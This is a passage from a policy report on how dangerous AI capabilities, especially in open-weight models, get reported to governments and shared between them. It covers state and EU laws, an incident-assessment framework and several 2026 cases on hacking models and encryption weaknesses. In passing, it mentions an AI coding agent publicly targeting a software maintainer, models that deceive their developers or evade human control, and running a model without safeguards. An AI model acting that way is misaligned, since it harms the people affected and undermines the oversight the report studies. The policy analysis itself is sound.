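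After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

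The Commission must inform the AI Board, on which every member state has a seat, before it uses these powers. This is the only arrangement here that requires a regulator to tell other governments about a danger before anyone is hurt. But the duty begins only when the Commission decides to act, and it covers only member states. Countries outside the EU, such as Switzerland, Kenya and Japan, would have to learn of the danger through informal contacts or published reports.

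The table gathers the answers to the two questions that matter most for downloadable weights.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Does a capability found after open release, with no harm yet, trigger a report? | Must any foreign government be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | No, unless the office adds a rule | No, but the office may share |
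| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer to the emergency agency and Attorney General | No | No |
| EU, serious incidents | Provider to the AI Office | No | No duty towards countries outside the EU |
| EU, Code of Practice model reports | Signatory to the AI Office | Probably, if it undermines the earlier explanation | No duty towards countries outside the EU |
| EU, qualified alert | Scientific panel to the AI Office | It can, if a majority of the panel agrees | Member states, if the Commission acts; no others |

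### Coordinated disclosure, a plan from 2024

A plan for reporting capabilities directly existed before any of these state laws. Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, a policy proposal from June 2024, adapted the computer-security practice of reporting flaws privately first. A "dual-use" capability is one that could serve attackers or defenders. The proposal took its examples of such capabilities from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI: making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons, automating the discovery of software flaws, and helping a model evade human control.

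The plan has three roles. Finders, who might work for the developer, a government laboratory or a university, discover a capability and report it to a coordinator. The coordinator is a clearing house inside the US government that decides which reports deserve attention and sends those to defenders, the agencies and companies that can act on them. Working groups, each under a lead agency, would divide the defence by type of danger, so that a biological finding would go to people who know biology.

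Two hypothetical cases show how the proposal would work. In the first, a developer finds a strong hacking capability before releasing a model, and the government and AI companies use the same capability to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the second, someone improves an open-source biological design tool until it gives meaningful help with designing pathogens, and agencies track the tool's progress while they build up countermeasures. The second case closely resembles the problem of models with downloadable weights, and the proposal includes no plan to recall the tool.

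Computer security was a slightly awkward example to follow, though. The aim was to give defenders as much time as possible before a finding became public. The developer of a hosted model can help by delaying release or tightening access, but once weights are published, someone else may repeat the discovery at any time, so nobody can promise defenders a fixed number of weeks.

The proposal also warned that there might be too many reports. Many of the experts interviewed for it independently complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, so companies afraid of penalties might report everything. As a precedent, the proposal cited CyberTipline, the American service for reports of online child sexual abuse, which has struggled to manage the reports it gets. King County's doctors had a milder version of the same problem with health department emails.

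Under the plan, Congress would appoint the coordinator and US agencies would lead the defence. The plan mentioned other countries mainly as subjects for the US government to monitor. Someone who found a dangerous capability in a Chinese model would report it to the US coordinator, which would have no duty to tell a third country such as Brazil.

Within months, on 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order, ending the federal reporting requirement that the proposal would have strengthened. The US AI Safety Institute, which the proposal called for Congress to fund, continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In November 2024 the institute had set up a task force with defence, energy, homeland security and health agencies to test models for national security risks, which resembled the proposed working groups. Congress does not appear to have created the proposed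 coordinator.

Three states have passed laws that create offices to receive reports of AI incidents, rather than reports of dangerous capabilities. The offices may forward these reports to the federal government. To leave room for a national system, all three laws also let developers satisfy the incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal rule, if officials designate one.

### Eight criteria, in order

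Gomez and colleagues start further along, with an incident that someone has already noticed, and ask whether it deserves international attention. Their framework is a flowchart, like Annex 2 of the health regulations, but with eight criteria where Annex 2 has four questions. An assessor works through them in this order:

1. **AI causation.** Was AI a cause of what happened, and how confident is the assessor?
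2. **Scope.** Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone exfiltrate its weights, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. **Harm.** Has recognised harm occurred, and has it reached one of the top two of five levels of severity?
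6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident require countries to coordinate?
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

There are three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response. "Alert" means that sharing information or offering help is enough. "Discard" means that no international response is needed. "Alert" provides the intermediate level that WHO lacks.

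The third criterion is based on the always-notify list, so an incident that meets it escalates before anyone has confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues say acting this early is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. The last condition is a good reason for a reporting duty. A developer may see a user getting help with a weapon but never learn what the user did next, while the police who find the weapon may never learn about the chatbot.

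### Ten incidents

The researchers then applied the framework to ten incidents, most of them real events and some allegations. They asked at which step each would escalate and on what evidence, and varied the facts to see when the answer changed.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked group uses Claude Code for cyber-espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users create sexualised deepfakes with Grok | Escalate | Severe once counted together |
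| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Severe once counted together |
| AI coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer | Alert | Did not meet the threshold to escalate |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military exclusion |
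| OpenAI allegedly fails to alert authorities about a future school shooter | Discard | AI was not a cause |
| Russian influence campaigns using generative AI | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Russian-linked websites seed AI training data with propaganda | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

The framework escalated five incidents, produced alerts for two and discarded three. It worked best on sudden, severe events where AI's role was easy to identify, such as the espionage campaign.

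The most worrying result is the ricin case, in which Indian authorities said they had disrupted a plot to use the poison. The incident did not get past the opening questions because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already knew some toxicology. That is defensible given the evidence, but police may need months to examine a suspect's devices, and by then it is too late to warn anyone about a model. The health regulations handle doubt better because they let a state consult WHO while it investigates. An AI framework could similarly provide for a provisional alert whenever a suspected weapons plot may have involved a model.

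The framework also excludes the school shooting, because AI did not cause it. The omission is odd because, if the allegation is correct, a company's systems flagged a dangerous person and the company told nobody. That would make this case the clearest failure to warn among the ten.

Two of the escalations are also debatable, and a stricter assessor could well have chosen "alert" instead. Gomez and colleagues report that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the required level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the framework has no way to combine those scores. The researchers escalated both after grouping the individual cases and judging the total harm severe.

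The researchers acknowledge that the test was small. They applied their own framework, and other assessors might have judged the same incidents differently. Haustein's survey tested Annex 2 with the officials who use it, but nobody has yet done the same for the AI version.

### Four faults in the existing rules

The exercise is more useful for what it shows about the laws. Gomez and colleagues identify four design faults, all relevant to published weights.

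The first problem they identify is waiting for confirmed harm when the danger comes earlier. They single out California's rule on stolen model weights, quoting a definition that requires death, injury or property damage. That definition comes from the whistleblower part of SB 53. The one that governs companies' reports leaves out property damage, so the trigger is even narrower than they suggest. They also identify California's category for models that deceive their developer as the only existing trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm. The Code of Practice's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches may be another, depending on whether the AI Office expects companies to report stolen weights before anyone has misused them.

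The second fault is assessing every incident by itself. At its peak, Grok's image feature produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and a reviewer who looked at them one at a time might never have raised an alarm. European financial rules require firms to assess together computer failures that share a root cause. The same method could link modest findings about an open-weight model. For example, one laboratory might show that the model can choose a pathogen, another that it can correct failed experiments, and a third that it can get round DNA screening. None of these findings may justify a warning alone, but they could be assessed together because they concern the same weights.

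The third fault is that some thresholds are hard to apply. An engineer can't easily tell from a server log whether a model has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage are clear, but they exclude a breach that does documented psychological harm to 10,000 people. The financial rules again offer a compromise, with several moderate thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, two affected member states or more than a day of disruption. Equivalent thresholds for capabilities would be hard to write, because nobody is affected until somebody misuses the model.

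The fourth is treating a lasting condition as if it were an event. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This condition has no start or end date and constantly crosses borders. Declaring a permanent emergency would make the alarm meaningless, but if no emergency were ever declared, nobody would respond. The researchers suggest following the example of banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and react when losses exceed a set tolerance. Developers would first have to agree on categories of harm and then monitor them continuously.

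A capability in published weights is also a lasting condition, but it can become easier to use if someone finds a better elicitation method, the hardware gets cheaper, or a modified version spreads. A rule triggered by such changes would be more useful than one triggered by an "incident".

The researchers also describe a "detection asymmetry": developers see most early signs of danger but have the least reason to report them, which is an argument for requiring them to report. This holds for hosted models, but an outsider may well be the first to notice danger in a downloaded model, and the three state laws put no duty on outsiders.

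### Stolen weights and published weights

The framework lists theft of model weights for immediate escalation, even if the thief hasn't used them yet. Publishing the weights is a larger loss of control because it gives the model to everyone, while theft gives it to one group, perhaps a foreign intelligence service that will keep it to itself. But on the plain wording, this item doesn't cover publication, because a release the owner agreed to is not exfiltration.

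A very literal reading of "loss of developer control" might include publishing a model. Every open release, even of a small model with very limited abilities, would then call for international coordination, and governments would soon ignore the category.

The two situations can be reconciled by treating a confirmed dangerous capability in a published model as the counterpart of a theft. In both cases, people outside the developer's control have a dangerous model, but the two facts become known in the opposite order. When someone steals a powerful model, its developer usually has a fair idea of what it can do, and the new information is who has it. With published weights, everyone knows from the start who can get the model, but someone may discover what it can do only later.

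It is unclear whether the framework would treat the nerve agent finding that way. Read broadly, the third criterion covers it, because a model has assisted with a chemical weapon. But Gomez and colleagues write that red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, may reveal such risks before deployment, and that escalation becomes a question when someone observes them in production use. Here, only a laboratory has seen the capability. If the third criterion does not apply, the assessor moves on and finds no earlier incidents and no harm. There was no near miss either, since nobody came close to an attack. The finding's relevance to other countries might still produce an "alert". Otherwise, the finding would reach the end of the flowchart and be discarded.

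The framework's wording covers hacking abilities less well, because the third criterion doesn't mention them. The espionage campaign still triggered immediate escalation, so the researchers seem to apply the criterion more broadly than it is written. But a real attack on several countries is a clearer case for escalation than a test result. Anyone adapting the framework for open weights would need to add hacking explicitly and say that a confirmed test result counts.

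### Proposals for sharing between governments

Neither the state laws nor the two frameworks specify who would pass a warning from one government to another. A July 2026 proposal called for an AI threat fusion centre, named after the American offices set up after the attacks of September 2001, where police and intelligence agencies pool information. Such a centre could compare a laboratory's finding with intelligence about who is trying to use the model, which might have helped in a case like the ricin plot. Unless other countries had staff there, it would still mostly inform one government.

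On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Including risks is promising because disclosure could then cover dangerous capabilities that haven't yet hurt anyone. Negotiators would have to decide whether governments must disclose risks to one another or only make companies disclose them at home.

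Finland and Norway have led a separate initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed it, and the EU has backed it (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has acknowledged that Washington opposes international regulation on the grounds that it would hold back innovation. Without the United States, a monitoring body could still test any model that American companies release, but it would depend on voluntary disclosure or leaks to learn about their unreleased models.

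## Warnings about AI capabilities that governments gave and received in 2026

No treaty or law specified who should be told about the AI capabilities that worried governments in 2026. Companies and intelligence agencies decided case by case, so some governments received a classified briefing while others received a press release.

### Mythos: software makers first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that the company said could find and exploit flaws in computer systems better than all but a few people. Anthropic issued the warning because of its own test results. California's incident rule, the only one of the three state laws then in force, did not require a report because nobody had yet been hurt.

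Anthropic had no plans to make the model generally available. It set up Project Glasswing, which let chosen organisations use the model to find and fix software flaws. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, according to Fortune (2026). It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

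Telling software makers first has an advantage that public health can't quite match. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, customers in every country receive the fix, even where the government knows nothing about the flaw. A hospital in Ghana is protected once it installs the update, unless it runs old software that nobody maintains or equipment from a manufacturer outside the project.

Forecast International's *Anthropic’s “Mythos” Strikes Fear in the Hearts of Cyber Defenders* (2026) says Anthropic reportedly briefed senior officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms* quotes Anthropic as describing "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model's uses in attack and defence. But ABI Research, a technology consultancy, wrote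 that Project Glasswing largely excluded governments, although some US agencies tested Mythos despite President Trump's ban on Anthropic. It argued that regulators therefore lost a head start on updating security standards.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, checked the claim by testing Mythos independently. It judged the model's hacking abilities a "step up" from those of other leading models, according to Just Security, a website on national security law. The independent test matters because Anthropic had an interest in people believing that its new model was exceptionally capable. Governments without access to Mythos had to rely on Anthropic's account or Britain's.

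*‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*, a bibliography, lists an article by Mozur and Satariano whose headline describes emergency responses from central banks and intelligence agencies around the world while Anthropic decided who got access. On 7 July, three months after Claude Mythos launched, Brussels was still dependent on American models as it pitched an AI cybersecurity plan, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026).

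Just Security also notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5% to 6% of discovered vulnerabilities, so finding thousands more might do less harm than it sounds. However, the share has been low partly because experts need a lot of time to turn a flaw into a working attack. Mythos could do this by itself, potentially within minutes or hours, so the old percentage is a poor guide to what would happen if many people had such a model.

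Anthropic later expanded the project and said that conversations with governments had shaped the expansion. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A US order of 12 June then barred foreign nationals from the newer Mythos 5. As written, the order would have shut out British government testers. A foreign laboratory's ability to check a hosted model therefore depends on the developer's home government as well as on the developer.

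### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June, eleven weeks after the Mythos announcement, the heads of cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued a joint call to action. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) has six signatures because two US agencies signed it: CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and communications intelligence.

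The agencies expected the most advanced AI models to exceed what industry was prepared for and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They advised businesses to:

- take unnecessary systems off the internet and isolate those that don't need to be exposed;
- install security updates faster;
- deal with old systems that no longer get updates;
- limit who can reach critical systems;
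- rehearse their response to a break-in.

The agencies themselves acknowledged that these actions "are not new".

The leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies named no model, company or test. New Zealand's NCSC, in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), came closest to giving a trigger when it referred to AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale. Anthropic had reported very similar capabilities in Mythos, and the US order had been issued only ten days earlier, so Mythos was probably at least part of the reason. Particle.news' *Five Eyes Warns Frontier AI Will Reshape Cyber Risk in Months* also connects the two events, but only by their timing.

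The statement has the same weakness as WHO's first notice about Wuhan. The statement's advice was sound, but it set no deadline and gave no evidence that anything had changed since the previous year, so an executive could agree with it and do nothing. If a bank asked its security team to justify a faster update schedule, the team could cite only the agencies' authority.

Publishing the statement gave every other country the same text on the same day. Its advice also works against an attacker using any model, including one that nobody has tested. The five governments may well have exchanged more detailed findings in private, since they called their partnership "deep and transparent", but that would not have helped a ministry in Brazil or Poland.

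### A downloadable model said to match Mythos

Eight days later, Mallett (2026) reported in *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, could detect security vulnerabilities as well as Mythos, although it was weaker than the leading American models at general tasks. Its developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), had released it with open weights, so anyone could download it. It was also much cheaper to use than comparable US models.

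The evidence in that report is thin. Mallett attributes the comparison to "researchers" without naming them or describing their test. To judge it, another laboratory would need to know which software the researchers had used, how many real flaws each model had found, and how often each had reported a flaw that wasn't there, because a model that flags everything will find all the real flaws and still be useless. Until those details were available, a government should have treated the report as unconfirmed.

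The comparison also covered only the detection of flaws, while the more alarming claim about Mythos was that it could exploit them without expert help. Someone who can only find a flaw still has to work out how to exploit it, which is the slower task. Even if GLM-5.2 matched Mythos on the reported test, the report doesn't show whether it was just as good at exploitation or far less dangerous.

GLM-5.2 was easier to test than Mythos because any laboratory with enough hardware could download it and run tests without asking Z.ai or the Chinese government. But testing whether it matched Mythos also required access to Mythos, and in late June the US government was allowing only about 100 businesses and federal agencies to use the latest version. A laboratory outside that group could still measure what GLM-5.2 could do, which would be enough for a warning.

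If the researchers were right, a downloadable model had caught up on this one skill within twelve weeks of the Mythos announcement. The International AI Safety Report's estimate of less than a year for the general gap would be far too reassuring for cybersecurity. Anthropic had predicted that cheap, fast models with powerful hacking abilities were "around the corner". Project Glasswing's partners would have had about three months to fix their software before outsiders had a comparable tool, and many organisations take longer than that to install updates.

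GLM-5.2 could be dangerous without fully matching Mythos. Travis Lanham, a founder of the security firm Armadin, pointed out that an attacker could run it "locally without safety guardrails" and train it for particular targets. A criminal may find such a model more useful than a stronger one that keeps refusing requests and whose developer can close the criminal's account.

The Five Eyes statement came out eight days before Mallett's report and named no model, so it did not serve as a warning about GLM-5.2. In September, US agencies published an advisory about Chinese AI companies, but it concerned a different issue.

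### Two governments on each other's companies

That advisory, which the NSA released with the FBI and CISA on 8 September, accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Mallett mentions reports that Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 this way from the American models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. How a company trained a model matters a great deal to its competitors, but a hospital protecting its network needs to know what the model can do, and an accusation of copying doesn't include that information.

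Five days later, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the country's internet regulator. He wrote that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model, marked a point at which AI was greatly improving the discovery of vulnerabilities and the development of malware. He said this brought serious risk to China's critical information infrastructure. According to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), Chen listed six AI risks altogether and gave no example of an attack.

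Chen's warning was more specific than the Five Eyes statement, because Chinese network operators could learn from it which models worried the ministry. But anyone following the news about Mythos could have learned of the danger five months earlier. Chen probably relied on public accounts of the models, since the United States had worked hard to keep Mythos out of China. Britain's tests support his basic claim about Mythos, but his article added no new evidence.

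Chen wrote for readers in China. The journal published his article through its WeChat account, and people abroad learned which models it named from a Taiwanese newspaper and Business Insider. If Chen's ministry knew of an actual attack with either model, other governments could have used that information, and a public article was a poor way to send it to them.

In both cases, a government publicly criticised the other country's companies. It is hard to tell how much of the criticism came from honest alarm and how much from rivalry. An AI notification system would have to account for the same rivalry.

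### Published attacks on encryption

The third episode began on 28 July, when Anthropic publicly released *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described two findings that Anthropic's researchers had made with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The other was a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use.

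These two findings also differ in how easily outsiders can verify them. If an attack runs in a few hours, its discoverers can share the code for others to run. When an improved attack would still take far too long to run, outsiders have to check the improvement on paper or use a computer-checked proof, and an expert still has to confirm that the proof is about the right statement.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new American post-quantum encryption standards, which are designed to withstand a future quantum computer. One paper described a new way for such a computer to attack two of the standards, and the other three supported the security of lattice methods. The attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers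 say* (Martin, 2026).

Outside cryptographers quickly assessed the research and found it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use, according to the summary in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). On 2 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). The next day NIST, the US standards agency, said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026).

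Outside cryptographers and two government agencies published their views within three days, and anyone who doubted them could read the papers. But rumours had circulated for two weeks before the papers came out, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, one of the most common encryption methods. The papers should have calmed the speculation, but two days later the US government announced that there was also something it could not discuss.

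### The findings nobody published

The announcements came in this order:

- **2 December:** The NSA tells operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies have disclosed discoveries that weaken some encryption in current use. In a joint statement, ONCD, NSA, and CISA (the first is the White House's cyber office) say there is no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies endorse the faster transition.
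- **3 December:** The NCSC confirms that the discovery is separate from the lattice papers.
- **5 December:** Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they made the discoveries.
- **6 December:** Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, passes on a report by Axios about what the companies had told the agency.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. Both companies promptly reported them to the US government and discussed with it what to disclose and when. They decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

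Without those dates, outsiders can't tell whether the government waited days or months before it warned anyone. The NSA might have had good reasons for a delay, such as checking the work or protecting its own networks first, but only the people who decided when to send the warning can judge whether it did.

The evidence that the findings are real is reasonably strong, even though they are secret. Two competing companies reported weaknesses independently but did not say whether they had found the same ones. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He didn't say whether British experts had repeated the work or accepted the American assessment. NIST's statement doesn't help to confirm the findings because, as Soghoian points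 out, it seems to address only the published lattice research.

The reported claim that the companies could "plausibly" break encryption with more computing power would be consistent with the official reassurance, because a valid attack can still be too expensive to use today. Computing gets cheaper and attacks usually improve, so the reassurance will hold only for a limited time, and nobody has said publicly how long.

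### Britain, Europe and a company in San Francisco

The US government learned of the discovery first, directly from the companies. Britain then learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. When journalists asked Whitehouse who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he said those questions were "for NSA". Britain therefore knew something important about encryption its citizens use, but did not control what it could tell them. The Prime Minister's office publicly agreed with the NSA's assessment and added that the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

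Some private companies were also briefed before many governments. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, wrote that his firm had been "briefed on something" and that it was a big deal. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) includes his post among those it collects. Briefing Cloudflare makes sense for the same reason as giving Microsoft early access to Mythos, since Cloudflare can upgrade the protection of many websites at once.

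European Union countries worried that the United States was not giving them full information. Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), a summary of a Politico report, describes officials who had to assess the risk and reassure the public without enough reliable information. European banks and ministries use the same encryption as American ones. For a public-health threat, the health regulations would have required WHO to send every state, in confidence, the information it needed to respond. No organisation had that duty for encryption, so countries that Washington did not confide in had to rely on press releases and social media.

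The US government could have told allied governments which encryption methods to replace first without explaining how to break them, and it may have told some allies. Sharing the details with everyone would have been reckless, because any intelligence service that received a method for breaking encryption could use it.

The advice itself began to reveal the secret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to protect websites. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular cryptography library, studied which methods the guidance singled out and published a guess about which one was affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier then said a reliable source had told him much the same. They may be wrong, but any list of things to fix gives readers some idea of what is broken, and a capability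 warning with specific instructions would have the same problem.

### Urgent, but not an emergency

The public received several different messages about how fast to move.

| Who | What they said about timing |
|---|---|
| NSA | Operators of the most sensitive US networks should accelerate immediately |
| NIST | Organisations should aggressively accelerate, starting with high-risk systems |
| NCSC | No change; highest-priority systems by the end of 2030 |
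| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems in the first half of 2027, critical ones sooner |

These dates can all be correct, because a classified military network has more to lose than a small business, and enemies may already be storing its messages to decrypt later. AI companies' systems are also newer and easier to change than a hospital's. Still, the two companies that know most about the findings plan to finish more than three years before Britain's deadline for its most important systems, so an IT manager could reasonably ask which example to follow.

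Cybersecurity experts urged calm, saying they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still wanted businesses to adopt the new encryption methods quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the matter a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. But Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called an NSA warning of this kind "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The experts who saw no evidence were right about the public record, but the relevant evidence was secret, so their doubts count for less than doubts about a published result would.

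Confusion unsettled the markets and the public. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies rose, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). By Saturday a US official felt the need to say that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people didn't have to hoard food. Soghoian worries more that a rushed upgrade could knock important systems offline. That seems a more serious risk than a few bad days in the markets, because hospitals and air traffic control depend on those systems.

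The warning's one great strength was that the remedy already existed. Engineers could start moving to post-quantum cryptography without knowing anything about the attack, and Whitehouse said that this cryptography already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. People with up-to-date devices would get the upgrade automatically. A vague warning is much less useful when the defence depends on the details. For example, if a DNA-synthesis company were told only that some model could help with some pathogen, it would not know which orders to examine.

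### Asking the codebreakers

The NSA protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it has reasons both to fix a weakness and to keep it secret. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses and had been using them, a question nobody outside it can answer. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it discovers, but he considers it biased towards secrecy and doubts that it even covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. An agency with this conflict should not be the only recipient of warnings about hacking capabilities, and other governments would have good reason to distrust what it chose to pass on.

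The companies and the government also disagreed about whether to keep looking for weaknesses in encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI continued their tests after a request to stop expanding this research, according to The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026). They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The second point is persuasive, since laboratories in other countries are also improving quickly. But every new finding is another secret that someone could steal, which is presumably one reason the companies restricted access to their strongest models and tightened security around them.

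According to Constantin, Axios compares the NSA's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If a company reports a dangerous capability to the US government, the government may therefore block its product under unpublished rules. Anthropic and OpenAI reported anyway, but this risk gives smaller developers another reason to test less.

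## A notification procedure for downloadable weights, worked through

The procedure below was devised for this report from the parts of the earlier cases that seemed to work. No government has adopted it, and the example used to test it is invented.

A Chinese company publishes the weights of a model called Lantern, and people download it several million times, mostly from an American website. Four months later a university group in Canada spends three weeks and $60,000 training Lantern further on hacking exercises. The original model never gets through the group's simulation of a water company's network. The retrained one takes control of the pumps in six attempts out of ten, with no human help. The group knows of no real attack, so none of the American state laws would require anyone to report the result, but the group tells the Canadian government anyway.

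### Annex 2 rewritten for weights

Canadian officials must decide whether to notify other countries. Under Annex 2 of the health regulations, two yeses out of four questions are enough. A literal translation of the questions would be:

1. **Seriousness.** Could someone use the capability to cause serious harm?
2. **Surprise.** Does it go beyond what the developer's tests and earlier warnings led people to expect?
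3. **International spread.** Is there a significant risk that the capability will cross borders?
4. **Restrictions.** Are other governments likely to restrict the model, or have they started asking about it?

The question about spread is useless here. Lantern is already in most countries, so the answer is yes, but it would also be yes for any popular open-weight model, including a harmless one. Gomez and colleagues had the same problem with psychological harm from chatbots, which always met their cross-border test. Because one yes is guaranteed, officials need only one more to satisfy the two-yes rule.

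Suppose each question would normally get a yes for 30% of findings, and the answers are independent. Out of 1,000 findings a year, 348 would get two or more yeses, and officials would have to notify them. If the answer on spread is always yes, that number rises to 657. The instrument already produces too many false alarms when it is used for disease.

A better third question is whether the capability exceeds what is already freely available. The answer varies between findings and affects whether a warning would give defenders new information, since they already have to cope with what other downloadable models and public hacking tools can do.

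Even with that change, a trivial capability could qualify if it was surprising and foreign officials were asking about it. The procedure therefore requires a yes to both the seriousness and availability questions. On the same assumptions, 90 findings out of 1,000 would pass. The other two answers affect how officials handle the notice. A surprising capability probably needs new advice, and if other governments are about to restrict the model, they should get an accurate account before they act on a rumour. Officials who can't yet answer one of the required questions should consult other governments' laboratories in confidence, much as states can consult WHO.

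Lantern's capability is clearly serious. Whether it exceeds what is freely available takes more work.

### What counts as freely available

The comparison should be with the strongest other open-weight models. Hosted models don't count, because their developers can withdraw access.

Government laboratories already make similar comparisons. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

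In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 against GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model for hacking. One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these averages:

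| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---:|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. It was far behind the closed models but exceeded what was freely available. Whether six more steps warrant an international warning is a matter of judgement, so the procedure needs a fixed threshold so that officials don't argue about it each time.

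A rule that requires a fixed gain over the best existing open model can miss a large improvement made in small increments. Suppose the rule required a gain of ten steps, the best open model reached step 11 of the attack, and later models reached steps 17, 24 and 32. The gains would be six, seven and eight steps, so no release would trigger a warning, although downloadable models had gone from completing a third of the attack to all of it. OpenAI's researchers raised this worry about their own comparisons in 2025. Measuring the gain from the level reported in the last warning would fix the problem. If that level was step 11, the model that reached step 24 would trigger a new warning.

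Comparing a retrained Lantern with models that nobody has retrained would exaggerate how unusual it is, so the Canadian group should also give the strongest rival the same $60,000 of training. In the example, the group does this and the rival succeeds once in ten attempts, so the answer is yes.

### The missing case definition

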